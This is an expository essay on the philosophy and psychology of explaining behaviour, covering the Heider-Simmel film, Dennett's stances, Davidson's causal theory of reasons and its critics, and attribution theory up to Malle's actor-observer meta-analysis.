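# How people explain what other agents do and believe: reasons, causes and purposes

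## What does it mean to explain what someone does?

To explain what someone does is to say why they did it. People constantly ask and answer this question about friends, strangers and themselves. Psychologists study how people reach their answers, and philosophers ask what counts as an answer. Both fields call the thing that needs explaining the *explanandum*. It is often an action, but it can also be a feeling or a belief. An early, much-cited experiment on the subject showed only cardboard shapes on screen.

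### A film of moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move at various speeds. The only other thing shown is a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The experimenters made the film by laying the shapes on a glass plate and shifting them a little between exposures.

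They asked a first group of 34 viewers to write down what happened. Thirty-three wrote about living things. Two saw birds and the others mostly saw people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, and she slips into a room. The first man follows and corners her, but she escapes with the second man. Blinded by rage, the first man smashes the walls. The remaining viewer described the events almost entirely in geometric terms, but she called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

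A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and then answered questions, several of which began with "why". When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said that it was afraid or wanted protection. When asked why the triangles fought, half said that two men were fighting over a woman, while 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's character, saying it was a bully. These questions presupposed that there were persons and a fight, so the agreement in this group is weaker evidence than the fact that 33 out of 34 people saw living things without any prompting.

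A disc's movement through a gap does not by itself show fear. Heider and Simmel pointed out that the same movement could be hiding, chasing or being pushed, and that viewers inferred the motive from what happened around it. Viewers took the disc to be hiding because it goes in while the triangles are fighting, and the large triangle to be in pursuit because it goes in just before it chases the disc around the room. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied widely. One viewer saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another saw a couple quarrelling over their child.

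The basic effect has held up. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* repeated the exercise 75 years later with 32 new films and 66 viewers. The viewers again wrote of emotions and intentions unprompted, though some did this much more than others and the amount also varied by film. Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, studied those differences using two plain discs, one of which pursued the other more or less directly. Across people, more direct pursuit looked more like a chase, but each person had a characteristic pattern of response that was still present about two months later. Varrier and colleagues caution that such reports may reflect what people see, how they decide what to call it, or both.

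The psychologist Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, thinks people can explain behavior easily only because they already have concepts such as agent, want and belief. Malle argues that an observer without these concepts who watched a customer take out a wallet in front of a cashier would see a large object handling a small one, and would be poor at guessing what comes next. He quotes an autistic writer who can work other people out by analysis, given time, but may miss something until hours or days later.

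### Four answers to one question

Suppose now that a woman leaves a party at half past nine, well before anyone else, and the host asks why.

One friend says that she had an early shift the next day, wanted to do it well, and thought she needed a proper night's sleep to do so. This is a *reason explanation*, which explains a deliberate action by the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent chose it.

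Another friend says that she left in order to get eight hours' sleep. This is a *teleological explanation*, an explanation by purpose, goal or function. Such explanations usually contain phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of", according to *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*. The answer overlaps with the reason explanation, since she wanted sleep, but it gives only her goal and leaves the host to infer her beliefs. Purposes can also explain things that nobody has reasons for, such as a zebra's stripes, which are for camouflage even though the zebra did not choose them.

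A third friend, a doctor, says she had been up since five, wine on top of sixteen hours awake had made her drowsy, and the drowsiness made her reach for her coat. This is a *mechanistic explanation*, which cites the preceding events or working parts that produced the outcome. The doctor could go on to describe the nerves and muscles involved.

The fourth answer is that if her shift had started at noon, she would have stayed. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. It can be very useful to a host who wants her to stay next time. It does not show whether the shift affected her through her deliberations or through the time she had set her alarm for.

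All four can be true of the same departure. A broader term, *mental-state explanation*, covers any explanation that cites what the agent believed, wanted, felt or intended. It includes reason explanations, but also explanations like "she blushed because she was embarrassed", where she didn't choose to blush.

Explaining what someone does is difficult partly because "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of the philosophy and psychology of explanation, takes this distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "Why are planets round?" only makes sense as "how come?", and the answer comes from physics. "Why are ball bearings round?" can also mean "what for?", because somebody made them round for a reason.

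The distinction long predates Dennett. Aristotle recognised four ways of answering "why?", and Miller illustrates them by asking why a pen contains ink. The pen is made of something that ink cannot leak through (the material cause). It is a pen, and pens contain ink (the formal cause). Somebody filled it (the efficient cause). Pens are for writing (the final cause). The efficient cause corresponds to mechanistic explanation and the final cause to teleological explanation. The other two matter less for explaining actions.

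### Causes, and two senses of "causal explanation"

In the simple counterfactual sense, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The early shift, for example, caused her early departure if she would have stayed without the shift. Miller traces this idea to David Hume, by way of the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis.

People can think this way. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which people watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened had they not. Eye-tracking showed that their eyes followed the path the ball would have taken. In Miller's account, though, the participants were asked for that judgement, so the result is better evidence that people can run such a simulation than that they run one whenever they name a cause.

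The plain test can miss a real cause. If another guest had been about to drag the woman home at twenty to ten anyway, she would have left early even without the shift, yet the shift is what made her leave. Miller gives an example of the same pattern: a man presses the remote to unlock his car, but his wife has already unlocked it with the key. Philosophers have more elaborate definitions to handle such cases, and there are rival accounts on which a cause raises the probability of its effect or passes energy to it. The plain test is good enough for most everyday explanation. It counts many things as causes, including the oxygen in the room and the meeting of the woman's parents, and which of them people mention is a separate question.

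"Causal explanation" is ambiguous. In a wide sense it means any explanation that cites a cause. Lewis used this sense when he wrote, in a passage Miller quotes, that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In a narrow sense it means an explanation that leaves out reasons and purposes. *Theorizing competition*, which compares how different disciplines study competition, uses the narrow sense when it contrasts "causal" explanations with "intentional" ones, which describe what people hoped to achieve. So one scholar may say that the woman's wish for sleep causally explains her departure, and another may deny it. Their disagreement may be only about the meaning of the term, but it may also be a substantive one about whether reasons are causes at all.

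Purposes seem not to fit the wide sense, because the sleep came after the departure. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva discuss the same puzzle in *Causal Explanation*, using the example of a detour to a café, which people explain by the coffee that comes at the end. On the philosopher Larry Wright's view, the goal is shorthand for an earlier cause, in this case the intention to get coffee. The zebra's stripes didn't come from an intention, but stripes hid its ancestors, and that is part of why the stripes are still there.

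People disagree about what even the wide sense covers. For example, the shapes of a square peg and a round hole seem to explain why the peg won't go through, but Lombrozo and Vasilyeva report that people disagree about whether geometry is a cause. They also report that nobody has produced a classification of explanations that everyone accepts.

From here on, "causal explanation" has the wide sense, and "mechanistic" describes an explanation that cites only preceding events or working parts. Psychologists use the similar term "cause explanation" more narrowly, for an explanation of behaviour that the person did not choose, such as a yawn.

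### Product, process and social act

"Explanation" can also mean a statement, the thinking that led to it, or the act of telling somebody. Miller distinguishes these three meanings. The host notices that a coat has gone. She considers boredom, a quarrel and the early shift, weighs them against what she knows of the woman, and settles on boredom. This is the cognitive process, and its product is the statement "she was bored". When another guest asks, the host says that there was an early shift, to spare everyone's feelings. This is the social act, and the statement she gives is different from the one she believes.

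Philosophers call this kind of thinking abduction, or inference to the best explanation. When something surprising happens, a person comes up with hypotheses, judges how plausible each one is and accepts the best. *Motivated explanation* proposes that people also search their memories for ready-made explanations, and that they filter the candidates early using a rough sense of what counts as a cause.

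Explaining something can help people learn even when their explanation is wrong. The psychologist Lombrozo, in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, describes a study in which eighth-grade pupils read a text about blood circulation. Some explained it to themselves as they read, and others read it twice. Those who explained it did better on a later test, although many of their explanations were incorrect.

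Some philosophers define explanation in terms of communication. *Explanatory pragmatism* defines an explanation as an act of conveying information to an audience so that the audience gains some relevant understanding. On this view, a true statement that its audience could not possibly follow is a bad explanation. Most people seem to use the word in a similar way. Lombrozo reports in *Explanation* that Waskan and colleagues told people about a scientist's model of how distant galaxies produce bursts of gamma rays. People were more willing to call the model an explanation if a normal human could actually understand it than if understanding it was merely possible or was impossible.

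People also give explanations for purposes other than understanding. A justification, for example, argues that a decision was good, and it need not report how the person came to make it.

Explanations are usually said to help people predict and control things. Miller credits the psychologist Fritz Heider with the idea that people want explanations because they want a stable picture of someone, which they can use to foresee and influence what that person does. But prediction doesn't always require explanation. Keil and Wilson observe that three-year-olds can reliably predict what objects and people will do, even though they can hardly explain anything.

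But three-year-olds do make mistakes about false beliefs, and explaining helps them improve. Lombrozo's *The structure and function of explanations* describes a study by Amsterlaw and Wellman in which young children had to say where a bear would look for an object that had moved while the bear slept. Most picked the object's true location, which the bear could not have known. Over several weeks, children who regularly had to explain the right answer improved more than children who saw just as many right answers but explained only half of them. The first group also had more sessions, which may account for some of the difference.

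Explanations also help people assign blame. Malle notes that people hold an agent more responsible for what the agent did on purpose, and that if the harm was accidental, they ask whether the agent could have prevented it and had a duty to. An offended host and a worried one may therefore want different things from an explanation of the same early exit. Lombrozo expects the functions of explanation to compete, so the most persuasive explanation may not be the most useful for prediction.

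### Three stances on a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) approaches explanation through prediction. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances, that someone playing chess against a computer could use to predict its next move.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but hopeless in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because there is flood water in the machine.

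From the *design stance*, the player ignores the state of the wires and relies on what each part is for. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions to work out the reply. The prediction is reliable only if every part works as designed.

From the *intentional stance*, she treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She works out the best move given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information the machine has, which might include her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, and expects the computer to make that move. Dennett wrote that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only workable one for an opponent. Her prediction can still fail if the program has a flaw or if she is too weak a player to find the best move.

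Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. Without contradiction, the same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when improving it, and the physical stance when repairing it. The stances match the answers to the host's question fairly well. Reason explanations go with the intentional stance and mechanistic ones with the physical stance. *Explanation and inference* links explanations by function to the design stance, but an agent's own purpose, such as the woman's aim of getting eight hours of sleep, fits the intentional stance better. Counterfactual explanations can come from any of the three.

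People take the intentional stance towards one another by default, and Dennett noticed how hard it is to make them give it up. When a prediction about someone fails, they first suppose that the person had not heard, or wanted something else, and only much later that the person is irrational. Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer lets people explain and predict its moves. The stance does not require the beliefs to be real in any deep sense, and whether the woman's belief about her shift helped cause her to leave is a further question.

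## Are a person's reasons causes of what they do?

The woman who left the party early believed that she had an early shift and wanted to sleep before it. Philosophers disagree about whether this belief and desire caused her to leave, as a stone causes a window to break. If so, reason explanations are one kind of causal explanation, and the friend who mentions the shift and the doctor who mentions nerves and muscles can be describing parts of the same causal story. If not, it is less clear how the doctor's findings could bear on what the friend says.

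In the early 1960s many philosophers were sure that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, reports that they thought even someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. A single paper by Donald Davidson did most to overturn that consensus, and many philosophers now find it obvious that reasons are causes of actions.

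### The argument from two reasons

The paper was published in 1963 and is the first essay in Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*. It begins with what a reason is. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty, a lifelong taste or a passing urge. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together a *primary reason*. The woman, for example, wants to do whatever will get her a night's sleep, and she believes that leaving now will.

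A reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which people can describe in several ways. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler.

The next premise is that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Suppose that the woman's cousin was also at the party and kept asking her for a loan. She wanted to get away from him, and she knew that leaving would do it. So at half past nine she had two primary reasons to leave, and either would make sense of her departure. She may still have left only because of the shift. In that case, if someone tells the host that she left to get away from her cousin, the explanation is false, even though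 she did want to get away from him.

Something must therefore distinguish the reason she acted on from the reason she merely had. Davidson proposed that only the first caused her to leave. He considered at length a rival view, that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, a driver's raised arm makes sense once an onlooker sees it as signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but a driver who is approaching a turn and knows he ought to signal might raise his arm for some other reason. If the pattern is "an action done for a reason", it presupposes the relation between reason and action that needed explaining.

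Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, points out that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Opponents can answer it by finding another way to tell the reason a person acted on from the reasons she merely had.

### Older objections

Before 1963, the main argument against the causal view was that reasons and actions are logically connected. The philosopher A. I. Melden argued that a cause has to be distinct from its effect, but that a reason for an action is not logically distinct from the action. For example, one cannot say what the woman wishes to do without mentioning leaving.

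Davidson replied that causal relations hold between events, while logical relations hold between descriptions of them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but something did cause the fire. Besides, wanting to leave does not entail leaving.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had a subtler version, which Kietzmann reconstructs. If someone intends to ring a bell and thinks she must press the button to do so, then an observer who accepts all this must, to be consistent, describe her pressing as an act of ringing the bell. Von Wright may well be right that this link between reason and action is logical, but the same link holds for every reason a person has when she acts. It connects the woman's departure to her cousin as firmly as to her shift, so it doesn't show which of them she acted on.

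A second objection was that causes involve laws, and "people with early shifts leave early" cannot be refined into a law that predicts reliably. Plenty of people with early shifts stay late at parties. Davidson accepted this, but replied that people can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. A causal claim implies only that some law covers the case, and that law may use quite different terms, perhaps from neurology or physics. For example, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, nobody looks for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events.

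Another objection was that beliefs and desires are standing states, whereas causes are events. The woman, for example, had known about her shift all week. Davidson answered that some event activates the state, such as a driver noticing that his turn is coming up. In the woman's case, the event might have been a glance at the clock.

### Anscombe's question "why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives the person's reason for acting. Someone who replies "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. Someone who knocked a cup off the table because a face at the window made her jump can say why, but she gives what Anscombe called a mental cause, not a reason. Anscombe denied that giving a reason was a way of giving a cause.

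On her account, people know what they are intentionally doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. She called this *practical knowledge*. Unlike with ordinary knowledge, if a man writes something other than what he thinks he is writing, the mistake is in the writing and not in the thought. Kietzmann uses this idea to answer Davidson. The woman's reason for leaving is the one that figures in her practical knowledge of what she is doing. She may also know that she would like to escape her cousin, but she does not know herself to be leaving in order to escape him.

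Davidson doubted that intentional action always comes with such knowledge. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible, but if he is producing ten legible copies, he is doing so intentionally. Kietzmann finds the example marginal, since "he is making ten copies" can be true even if this attempt fails and he has to try again.

Self-deception is a more serious problem. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to Betty, who is in financial trouble. He sincerely believes he is doing it to help a friend, but he is doing it to appear generous. His practical knowledge, if it counts as knowledge, contains the wrong reason. The causal view can explain this, because Adrian is mistaken about what moved him. Davidson gives a similar example, in which someone poisons Charles and may be wrong about whether the motive was to spare him pain or to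 get him out of the way.

Von Wright's later work suggests a way to handle Adrian's case. The reason someone acted on is the one that features in the best interpretation of the action, and a good interpretation has to fit the person's character and history as well as what he says about himself. If Adrian's friends change his mind, von Wright thought, he connects his action with his motives in a new way rather than discovering a causal link that was already there. Kietzmann adds that people trying to work out why somebody acted look for this sort of fit and do not check for causes.

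People may work out which reason someone acted on by seeing which one fits the person's character, but that reason could still be a cause. Doctors can diagnose measles from a rash, although the disease is a viral infection. A defender of the causal view can likewise treat fit with character as evidence of which reason caused the action. Von Wright has to hold that there is no further fact beyond the fit. This is hard to believe when two interpretations fit equally well, as they might for a tired woman with an annoying cousin.

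### Purposes as basic facts

Other philosophers, including George Wilson, Scott Sehon and G. F. Schueler, answer Davidson by appealing to purposes. On their view, which Sehon calls *teleological realism*, "she left in order to get some sleep" states a fact that does not reduce to facts about causes.

Wilson proposed that the relation "for the purpose of" should replace causation in Davidson's account. On this view, the woman left for the purpose of sleeping, and not for the purpose of avoiding her cousin. In the lecture notes *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Speaks (2004) suggests how this might connect her reason to her act. Intentions, as Wilson understands them, are about a particular act, so the woman intends this particular walk to the door to get her home to bed. A general belief that leaving parties early leads to more sleep would need something to connect it to the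 act, but an intention already about the act may not.

Sehon (2005), in *Teleological Realism*, treats "she did this in order to do that" as the standard form of explanation for human behaviour. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, sets out the two principles behind it. The first is that agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, given their circumstances and beliefs. The second is that their goals are of value from their own perspective. Explaining an action means finding the goal that makes the most sense of it by these standards.

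Stoutland objects that many reasons are not goals. For example, he waves at a friend because the friend waved at him, and he is not trying to achieve anything by it. Speaks raises the same difficulty about things people do for their own sake. Davidson's attitudes can cover such cases more easily, because they include simply liking actions of a certain kind. The objection only limits how much of human behaviour purposes explain, and leaves open whether the purposes people do have are causes.

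### Where each side gets into trouble

In a later essay, from 1973, Davidson described a case that is awkward for his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They cause him to do it, and they would make sense of it as a deliberate act, but he does not do it intentionally.

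Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Some chains deviate outside the agent. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the chain has to match the agent's plan, at least roughly, and this one does not. His suggestion helps less with the climber, whose chain deviates somewhere between his thoughts and the movement of his hands. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action, even if we say that it must do so through a course of practical reasoning.

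The climber example shows that being caused by a suitable reason is not enough to make something an action done for that reason, but it does not show that an action could be done for a reason that played no part in causing it. Davidson had already said in 1963 that his conditions did not amount to a definition, and *On deviant causal chains* holds that the causal view can do without a general test for deviance. The example still weakens the argument for the view. Davidson complained that his opponents left the "because" in "she left because of her shift" unanalysed, but if he has to add "in the right way", he leaves part of it unanalysed too. A teleologist can say that the missing element is purpose, since the climber did not loosen his hold *in order to* be rid of the weight.

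The teleologist has trouble explaining what makes it true that the woman left in order to sleep, and not in order to escape her cousin. Sehon proposes asking what she would have done in other circumstances. If the trains had stopped, leaving would still have got her away from her cousin, but she would have had to walk half the night. If she would have stayed in that case, that suggests she left in order to sleep. This is a sensible test, and the host could use it.

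It can also give the wrong answer. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Sehon, describes a man called Joe who turns up his radio, either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Joe could be doing it to annoy his wife even if, had she been out, he would have done it to scare the cat. The fact that he would have turned it up without her there would then wrongly suggest that he was trying to scare the cat. Similarly, the cousin might have been enough to make the woman leave if she had had no prospect of sleep, even though he was not her reason for leaving that evening.

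Sehon replies that facts about what people would have done rest on basic facts about their purposes. In that case the counterfactuals are only evidence, and the two reasons differ just in that she was aiming at one and not the other. Defenders of the causal view cannot rely on simple counterfactuals either, since back-up causes make them fail in the same way. But they can say that the glance at the clock actually led to her getting up and the thought of the cousin did not, which is at least the kind of claim somebody could investigate.

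The philosopher Alfred Mele raises another objection to the teleological view. In his example, Norm intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat. Martians read his mind, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his body up the ladder just as he had planned. Norm's behaviour fits his goals, so it seems to count as action on Sehon's view, but Mele thinks that Norm is not acting. Sehon accepts that Norm is acting. If Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had squeezed his finger on the trigger, Sehon argues, people would hold him fully responsible. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece answers that people would do so only if they already thought the squeezing was something he did.

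Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, called the dispute a stalemate because one side has no account of deviance and the other has difficulty with counterfactual situations. That is a fair verdict on attempts to define acting for a reason. But the causal view still gives the more informative answer to the narrower question of what distinguishes two reasons that a person has at the same time.

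### What ordinary people assume

Davidson's argument is about what makes an explanation true. Psychologists often cite it to support a different claim, that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner states that produce behaviour. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues there is hardly any evidence for that claim.

The argument depends on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two ideas of a cause. An effect *depends* on something if it would not have happened without it, and something *produces* an effect if it brings the effect about. Curry accepts that people take actions to depend on beliefs, but he doubts that they take beliefs to produce actions. His alternative comes from Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 contrasted saying that a pane of glass broke because a stone hit it with saying that it broke because it was brittle. Ryle thought that explanations by belief were like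 the second. On this view, to say that the woman left because she believed she had an early shift is to say that leaving was part of a pattern, along with setting her alarm and refusing a third drink, without describing any mechanism in her head.

Curry reviews the evidence that might favour inner causes and finds that it fits Ryle's view equally well. Most children of about four can predict what someone with a false belief will do, and children who can do this tend to be better at counterfactual reasoning, but understanding dependence also requires that sort of reasoning. People also treat reasons differently from other causes of behaviour. In an example from Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, "she thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives Jessie's reason for punishing her son, whereas "she is a tyrant" explains the punishment without giving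 her reason. This doesn't show that people think of the reason as something inner that produces the action. Curry knew of no experiment on belief attribution designed to test whether they do, and found that researchers who assumed so tended to cite Davidson.

The most direct evidence he offers for his view is an experiment Lombrozo published in 2010. When an outcome depended on two people who had both acted intentionally, participants gave them very similar ratings as causes, even though a physical process connected only one to the outcome. So people seem to care less about production when purposes are involved. But the participants were judging whether people had caused an outcome, not whether a belief causes its owner to act, and they might have answered that question differently.

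Curry also tries to explain, without appealing to inner causes, how someone with two reasons can act on just one of them. Patrick believes that a drink in the fridge is both filling and delicious, and he fetches it because it is filling. According to Curry, walking to the fridge hungrily and walking there gluttonously are different actions that belong to different patterns, though he allows that they may look exactly alike. But then Patrick's walk seems to be a hungry one because of the reason he acted on, which is what Davidson was asking about. Curry also doubts that each action has a single reason that explains it, since "why did he walk to the fridge?" and "why did he fetch that drink?" have different answers. That is true, but the host asks a single question about the woman, and the shift and the cousin are competing answers to it.

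Curry grants that people may indirectly think of beliefs as inner causes, for instance by hinting at an urge that set someone moving. He also allows that they may endorse a mechanical theory of the mind when asked for one, since his subject is what they assume when they explain each other's behaviour from day to day.

Researchers could test Ryle's account by describing two women who have the same beliefs, wants and habits, and who would have done the same things in any other circumstances. The only difference would be that the thought of the shift prompts one to leave and the thought of the cousin prompts the other. In each case, the other reason would have led her to leave if the first had not. If participants explained the two departures differently, they would be attending to what produced them, and this would be hard to explain on Ryle's account. The stories should not state outright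 why each woman left, because that would give participants the answer.

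## How do people explain deliberate and unintended behaviour?

Psychologists have studied everyday explanations of behaviour since the 1950s, but for much of that time they paid little attention to reasons. They mostly asked whether people attribute a behaviour to causes inside or outside the person, which is why their approach is called *attribution theory*.

Work on this question began with Fritz Heider, one of the makers of the film about the triangles and the disc. In a 1958 book, he distinguished *personal causality*, in which someone brings about an outcome they intend, from *impersonal causality*, in which nobody intends the outcome. Suppose the woman at the party spills wine on her cousin. This is personal causality if she tips the glass to get rid of him, but impersonal causality if her sleeve catches the glass, even though her arm moved.

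Heider also listed factors that people use to explain success and failure, including ability and effort, which belong to the person, and task difficulty and luck, which belong to the situation. Later attribution theorists built on this distinction between person and situation, but gave much less attention to the distinction between intended and unintended behaviour.

### John and the comedian

Malle writes in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* (2003) that most textbooks teach attribution theory as some version of a model Harold Kelley published in 1967. Kelley proposed that people explain a response by checking what it varies with, much as a scientist compares experimental conditions.

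Suppose John laughs at a comedian tonight. An observer might know whether other people laugh at this comedian (*consensus*), whether John laughs at this comedian but not at others (*distinctiveness*), and whether John has laughed at this comedian before (*consistency*). If almost everyone laughs at the comedian, and John always does but laughs at hardly any others, the comedian is probably funny. If hardly anyone else laughs at the comedian, but John always does and also laughs at almost every other comedian, the explanation is probably something about John. If John has almost never laughed at this comedian before, the explanation is probably something about tonight.

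McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the model on male Yale undergraduates, using 16 short reports like the one about John. She gave 64 students all three kinds of information and another 23 none. Each student then chose whether the cause was something about the person, the thing the person responded to, the circumstances, or a combination. When the information pointed to the person, students chose the person 86% of the time, compared with 24% when they had no information. When it pointed to the thing the person responded to, such as the comedian, they chose that 61% of the time, compared with 18%. Low consistency led students to choose the circumstances. Consensus, or how other people responded, had a fairly small effect, the smallest of the three.

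These results show that people can reason as Kelley described. But McArthur acknowledged that her questionnaire could not show whether people look for this information when they aren't given it. The questionnaire also limited the explanations students could give. In one report, a man called Jack gave a lot of money to a car safety fund. A student who thought Jack wanted to prevent accidents and a student who thought he could never say no would both have had to choose "something about the person".

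### Broken windows and hot weather

A. R. Buss in 1978, and Locke and Pennington in 1982, objected that attribution theory confuses reasons with causes by putting reasons in the same category as things that are not reasons. This objection is compatible with reasons being a kind of cause, as Locke and Pennington's title, *Reasons and other causes*, suggests.

*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) gives an example in which one person says that a woman yelled at someone because he broke the window, and another says she yelled because it was so hot outside. Attribution theory treats both as situation causes. But the woman had the broken window in mind when she yelled, and it was her reason for yelling. The heat may have made her irritable without her thinking about it.

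Whether an explanation cites a person cause or a situation cause can also depend on its wording. Knobe and Malle ask how to classify the explanation that a man ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. It mentions both a thought in the man and a bear supposedly in the room. If the speaker leaves out "he thought", a person cause seems to become a situation cause, although the speaker's account of why the man ran has not changed.

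### Starting from whether the act was intentional

Malle's alternative is the *folk-conceptual theory*, so called because it describes the concepts that ordinary people use. According to this theory, people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional, and that judgement determines what kinds of explanation they consider.

Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, describes studies of how people judge whether a behaviour is intentional. They count it as intentional if the agent wanted some outcome, believed the behaviour would lead to it, therefore intended to do it, had the skill to do it, and was aware of doing it. People did not mention skill when researchers asked them to define acting intentionally. But when they read about a man who wanted a penny to land on heads, and it did, they said he had done this intentionally only if there was enough evidence that he had learned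 how. Without that skill, he might have intended the result but got it by luck.

If a behaviour was unintentional, people give a cause explanation, as they would for a yawn. If it was intentional, they usually give a reason explanation. Malle and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sentences:

- "Anne studied for the test all night because she wanted to do well."
- "Anne was nervous about the test results because she wanted to do well."

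Both sentences cite the same desire. In the first, Anne takes it into account and chooses to study. In the second, the desire makes her nervous without her choosing to be, and she may not even realise that it is the cause.

Malle asked one group of students to rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group to explain them. The more intentional the first group rated a behaviour, the more the second group explained it with reasons rather than causes, with a correlation of 0.93. He then tested whether an explanation affects how intentional a behaviour seems, using two ambiguous examples: driving above the speed limit and interrupting one's mother. Participants who read a reason for the behaviour judged it intentional, and those who read a cause judged it unintentional.

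When people give a reason explanation, they assume that the agent was aware of the reason and that the action was rational in light of the agent's beliefs and desires. It makes no sense, for example, to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she had no idea he had helped. If a man wants to get fitter and believes that running will do it, then it makes sense for him to intend to run, even if his belief is false or his desire is a bad one.

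People sometimes give a *causal history explanation*, which describes what led to an agent's reasons. For example, they might say that Kim did not vote because she is lazy, or because nobody in her family cares about politics. Kim presumably did not think "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote". Her laziness helps explain how she came to have her reasons, but it need not make not voting sensible. Causal history explanations can cite facts about the person, such as laziness, or about her surroundings, such as an apolitical family, so they include both sides of the old division into person and situation.

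People may also wonder how somebody managed to do something. If the woman got away without her cousin noticing, the answer may be that the kitchen has a back door. This explains how she could leave unnoticed, but not why she wanted to leave. Such explanations are most useful for difficult acts, where knowing that the agent wanted to do it leaves most of the question unanswered.

### Beliefs, desires and "she thought"

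Someone who gives a reason for an action can mention a desire or a belief. If Ian has been working long hours, a colleague might say that he wants a promotion, which is a *desire reason*, or that he realises the project is due in a week, which is a *belief reason*. One often implies the other, but Malle and colleagues argue that belief reasons reveal more about how the agent decided, including the options they rejected and the consequences they foresaw. Belief reasons make the agent look thoughtful, while desire reasons draw attention to what the agent wants or lacks.

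Speakers can also add or leave out a verb such as "thought" or "wanted". Someone who says that a neighbour turned on the sprinkler because the plants were dry seems to agree that they were dry. Someone who says that she did it because she *thought* they were dry suggests that she may have been wrong. Both speakers have the same theory of why she did it, but the second makes it explicit that the belief was hers and does not endorse it.

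People can distance themselves from their own past beliefs in the same way, as when someone says "I only locked the door because I thought you had left". Adding a verb of wanting does not create this distance, at least in English. "I'm rushing to be on time" and "I'm rushing because I want to be on time" express the same attitude to punctuality.

### Explaining oneself and explaining others

Attribution theory and Malle's theory differ on how people explain their own behaviour compared with other people's. Psychologists call the person who did something the *actor* and anyone else who explains it an *observer*. In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that actors tend to cite the situation, while observers tend to cite the actor's lasting dispositions. In one of their examples, a person explodes with rage at an insult. An observer concludes that she is irritable, but she knows that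 the insult was the latest in a long series.

This became one of the best-known claims in social psychology. In 2006, Malle published a meta-analysis of 173 studies of it, and he and his colleagues summarise the results in their 2007 paper. They measure differences with *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average *d* for the classic difference was between -0.015 and 0.095, depending on the method of analysis, and fell to zero after a correction for unpublished studies. Actors cited the situation more than observers did for negative events, but less for positive ones.

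However, most of those studies used rating scales. In the 20 that let people explain behaviour in their own words, *d* was 0.32. So Malle and colleagues used this method, the one most likely to support the classic claim, in their new studies.

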